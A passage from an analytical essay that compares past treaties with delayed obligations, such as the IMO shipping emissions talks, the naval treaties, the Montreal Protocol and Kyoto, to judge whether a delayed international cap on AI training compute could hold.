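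IMO members met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that the IMO postponed the planned vote because five days of earlier talks had failed to settle the main disputes. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the closing session instead approved a weaker outline as a basis for negotiation.

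The original framework had two levels of emissions targets for 2028 to 2035, with charges that depended on how far a ship missed them. The new outline starts with one level, splits it into two at an unstated date, and leaves the targets unspecified. It would also let companies comply by investing in cleaner shipping, which might earn them a return, instead of paying into a fund. Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes to the next session.

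More talks on the IMO's shipping rules are due in April 2027. Substantial changes must circulate for six months before adoption, the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026). The rules would then enter into force 16 months after adoption, according to PortNews. So even if countries agreed on a text in April, the rules could not start before about February 2029. Carbon Brief expects that ships will not have to comply until 2030 at the earliest.

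The sulphur limit was already law when its review came, so it would take effect unless opponents won a postponement, which could run to 2025 at the latest. The Net-Zero Framework wasn't law yet, so its opponents only had to prevent a decision.

### The cases compared

| Agreement | Main delayed duty | Delay from signature or approval | Main uncertainty | What happened during the delay | Outcome |
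|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties (1922, 1930) | Stay within tonnage totals in the 1930s | Nearly 7 years for London's totals | New weapons and Japan's future aims | Opponents of the limits took over Japan's navy | Main limits lasted until the end of 1936, then lapsed |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Halve CFC use by 1998, later for developing countries | 2 to 11 years, plus 10 for developing countries | Cause of the ozone hole and cost of substitutes | Substitutes arrived and members tightened the schedule | Largely met, with some cheating |
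| Kigali Amendment (2016) | Reduce HFCs in steps until 2047 | 2 to 30 years | Cost of substitutes, especially in hot countries | Industrialized countries started first | Still under way |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Limit emissions in 2008–2012 | 10 years | Economic growth and cost of cuts | The US refused to join; Canada's emissions rose | Met by those that stayed, some using credits |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Destroy declared stocks by 2007 | 14 years | Cost and safety of destruction | Plants opened late and deadlines moved | Completed in 2023 |
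| Sulphur limit for ships (2008) | Use fuel with at most 0.5 percent sulphur from 2020 | 11 years | Supply of clean fuel | A review confirmed the date | Met on time |
| Net-Zero Framework for ships (2025) | Limit greenhouse gases from fuel from 2028 | Nearly 3 years planned | Price and supply of clean fuel | The US and oil producers blocked adoption | Not adopted by December 2026 |

The table also shows that a long delay doesn't determine whether a schedule holds. The sulphur limit took effect on time after 11 years, while the Net-Zero Framework ran into trouble within six months of its approval.

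### What might explain the differences

The main danger for a delayed compute cap is that it will come to restrict a strong country more than that country expected, but this explains only some of the failures here. Canada probably fits best, since it signed a target and then found that meeting it would be much more expensive than missing it. The US had strong objections to Kyoto before it signed, so later changes can't explain most of its objections. It also opposed the Net-Zero Framework before the vote to approve the draft.

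When Japan left the naval limits in 1934, it had the lowest total of the three main naval powers and wanted to be their equal. In the two-country example, by contrast, the country that is ahead has a reason to leave the cap. An equal compute cap for both countries would avoid Japan's grievance, but it would resemble the common ceiling that Japan demanded and the US and Britain refused. The leading country might object to an equal cap for the same reason they did.

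The naval powers were also overconfident, which can prevent a deal. According to the Naval Institute's history, American and British leaders expected to win an arms race with Japan, so they weren't very worried when the last talks failed.

**Lower compliance costs are a better explanation for the schedules that held, but they don't explain all of them.** Companies found substitutes for CFCs, and refineries supplied low-sulphur fuel. Low-carbon shipping fuel is still much more expensive than conventional fuel. According to the Cyprus Mail, an amount of energy that cost $22.78 as conventional fuel in Singapore in October 2026 cost $48.47 as sustainable methanol, and low-carbon fuels made up less than 1 percent of the fuel that ships used. But governments finished destroying their chemical weapons even though it cost more than they had planned.

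During a delay, companies can also make investments that lead them to oppose the duty. Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* reports that some shipowners who had bought ships powered by liquefied natural gas sided with opponents of the Net-Zero Framework. But the International Chamber of Shipping, an industry group, said it wanted worldwide rules by 2029 so that owners could invest with confidence, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026).

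Compute fits this explanation poorly. The substitutes for CFCs cooled refrigerators without destroying ozone, but the obvious substitute for more training compute is a better algorithm, which would weaken the cap. Navies made a similar substitution when they built more cruisers under a limit on battleships. HFCs are a milder case, since they spared the ozone layer but added to global warming.

**Being able to detect cheating seems useful but not sufficient.** Detection deters a country only if it expects to lose something afterward. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, port inspectors can sample a ship's fuel, and a country can hide a battleship's exact weight but not easily the ship itself. Inspectors could also confirm the destruction of declared chemical weapons. But Canada left the Kyoto Protocol even though its own published emissions showed that it was missing its target.

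**Schedules tended to hold when countries that stayed out faced penalties.** The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with nonmembers. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricted trade with nonmembers in certain chemicals, and the American chemical industry urged the Senate to approve it partly to avoid those restrictions. Port inspectors could apply the sulphur limit to ships from countries that hadn't joined the rules. Kyoto had no comparable penalty for the US. With the Net-Zero Framework, the main threat was against countries that supported the agreement.

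A penalty works better when the members have more economic weight than the outsiders. The members of the early ozone agreement did, because the largest producers and buyers joined. If the US and China signed a compute cap, they could probably put heavy pressure on countries that stayed out. If one of the two left, the other would have much less power over it.

**Ease of exit is a poor explanation for which schedules held.** The Washington treaty had the longest notice period of these agreements, two years, but Japan still left. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave with 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests, and none has left. Montreal and Kyoto both allowed members to leave with a year's notice after an initial period, yet Canada left Kyoto and no country left Montreal. A short notice period matters more when a country can gain a lot by leaving.

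Finke's plan for ending an AI limit includes four months' notice. Finke notes that 72 percent of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. A country leaving the naval treaties had to wait two years before building openly, which gave its rivals much more time to respond.

Cheap compliance and penalties for countries that don't join therefore seem the most promising explanations, but these cases can't separate their effects. The Montreal Protocol had both, along with money for poorer countries and a good way to detect large violations, and it would be hard to say which of these it could have done without. People also remember these cases because they succeeded or failed in interesting ways. A fair test would start with all treaties that had delayed obligations, before looking at how they turned out.

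### Are warships or ozone a fair comparison with AI?

None of these agreements had to prevent a breakout that could give one country a decisive advantage in months. A country that secretly produced CFCs could make money, but it couldn't use them to dominate the others. Even the naval treaties faced a much slower danger. They allowed a country to start building most replacement capital ships three years before the old ones were due to retire, which suggests that such ships took about three years to build. If a rival started an illegal battleship, the others could expect to have years to find it and build their own, whereas a country that exceeded a compute cap might finish a training run in weeks.

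The naval comparison is still useful because the size of a country's fleet affected what it could later demand from its rivals. A country that kept to its limit while a rival built more could lose a war. According to the historian Stephen Pelz, whom the Naval Institute cites, the failure of the last naval conference began a naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor.

People who think AI agreements are possible draw on both arms control and ozone. Gan disputes the claim that rivals can't cooperate, citing the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, who defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. The US and the Soviet Union limited nuclear arms while remaining rivals. Gan also argues that agreements are easier when few countries are involved and they share high stakes, and that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

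Those are reasonable grounds for thinking an agreement is possible, but they offer little evidence about a long delay, and in Gan's model a pause becomes harder to maintain as compute grows. The arms control comparison therefore supports an agreement with good monitoring more than it supports six years of growth before the main limit applies.

Finke thinks the Washington treaty is relevant because it set measurable limits on ships that countries hadn't built yet. That is a fair defense of a numerical compute cap. But Finke also cites the treaty's relative success as a reason for an AI agreement to leave out a withdrawal clause if no country outside it could catch up. The treaty's history doesn't clearly support leaving one out, since any member could end the treaty from 1936 onward without giving a reason, and Japan did. Its success may have depended partly on countries knowing they could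 leave later.

Finke is more cautious about the ozone comparison, because ozone depletion was slow and fairly steady. Supporters can reply that a small number of companies made most CFCs, just as a small number make advanced chips. Governments could therefore limit CFC production at a few factories instead of watching every refrigerator. But an AI model trained before the cap might help its owner discover methods that need less compute, whereas old CFCs didn't help anybody make new ones with less equipment.

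How much countries fear what they are limiting may matter more than what kind of technology it is. Finke points out that governments accepted nuclear inspections they might otherwise have found too intrusive because they thought a nuclear war could be catastrophic for everyone. Finke's proposal assumes that leaders would come to see AI the same way. Trump's promise to keep the American lead suggests that this hadn't happened in the US by late 2026. The chemical weapons record gives some support to McBride and Thierer's view that authoritarian governments would cheat, but it also includes two former enemies that destroyed nearly 70,000 metric tons of weapons while inspectors watched.
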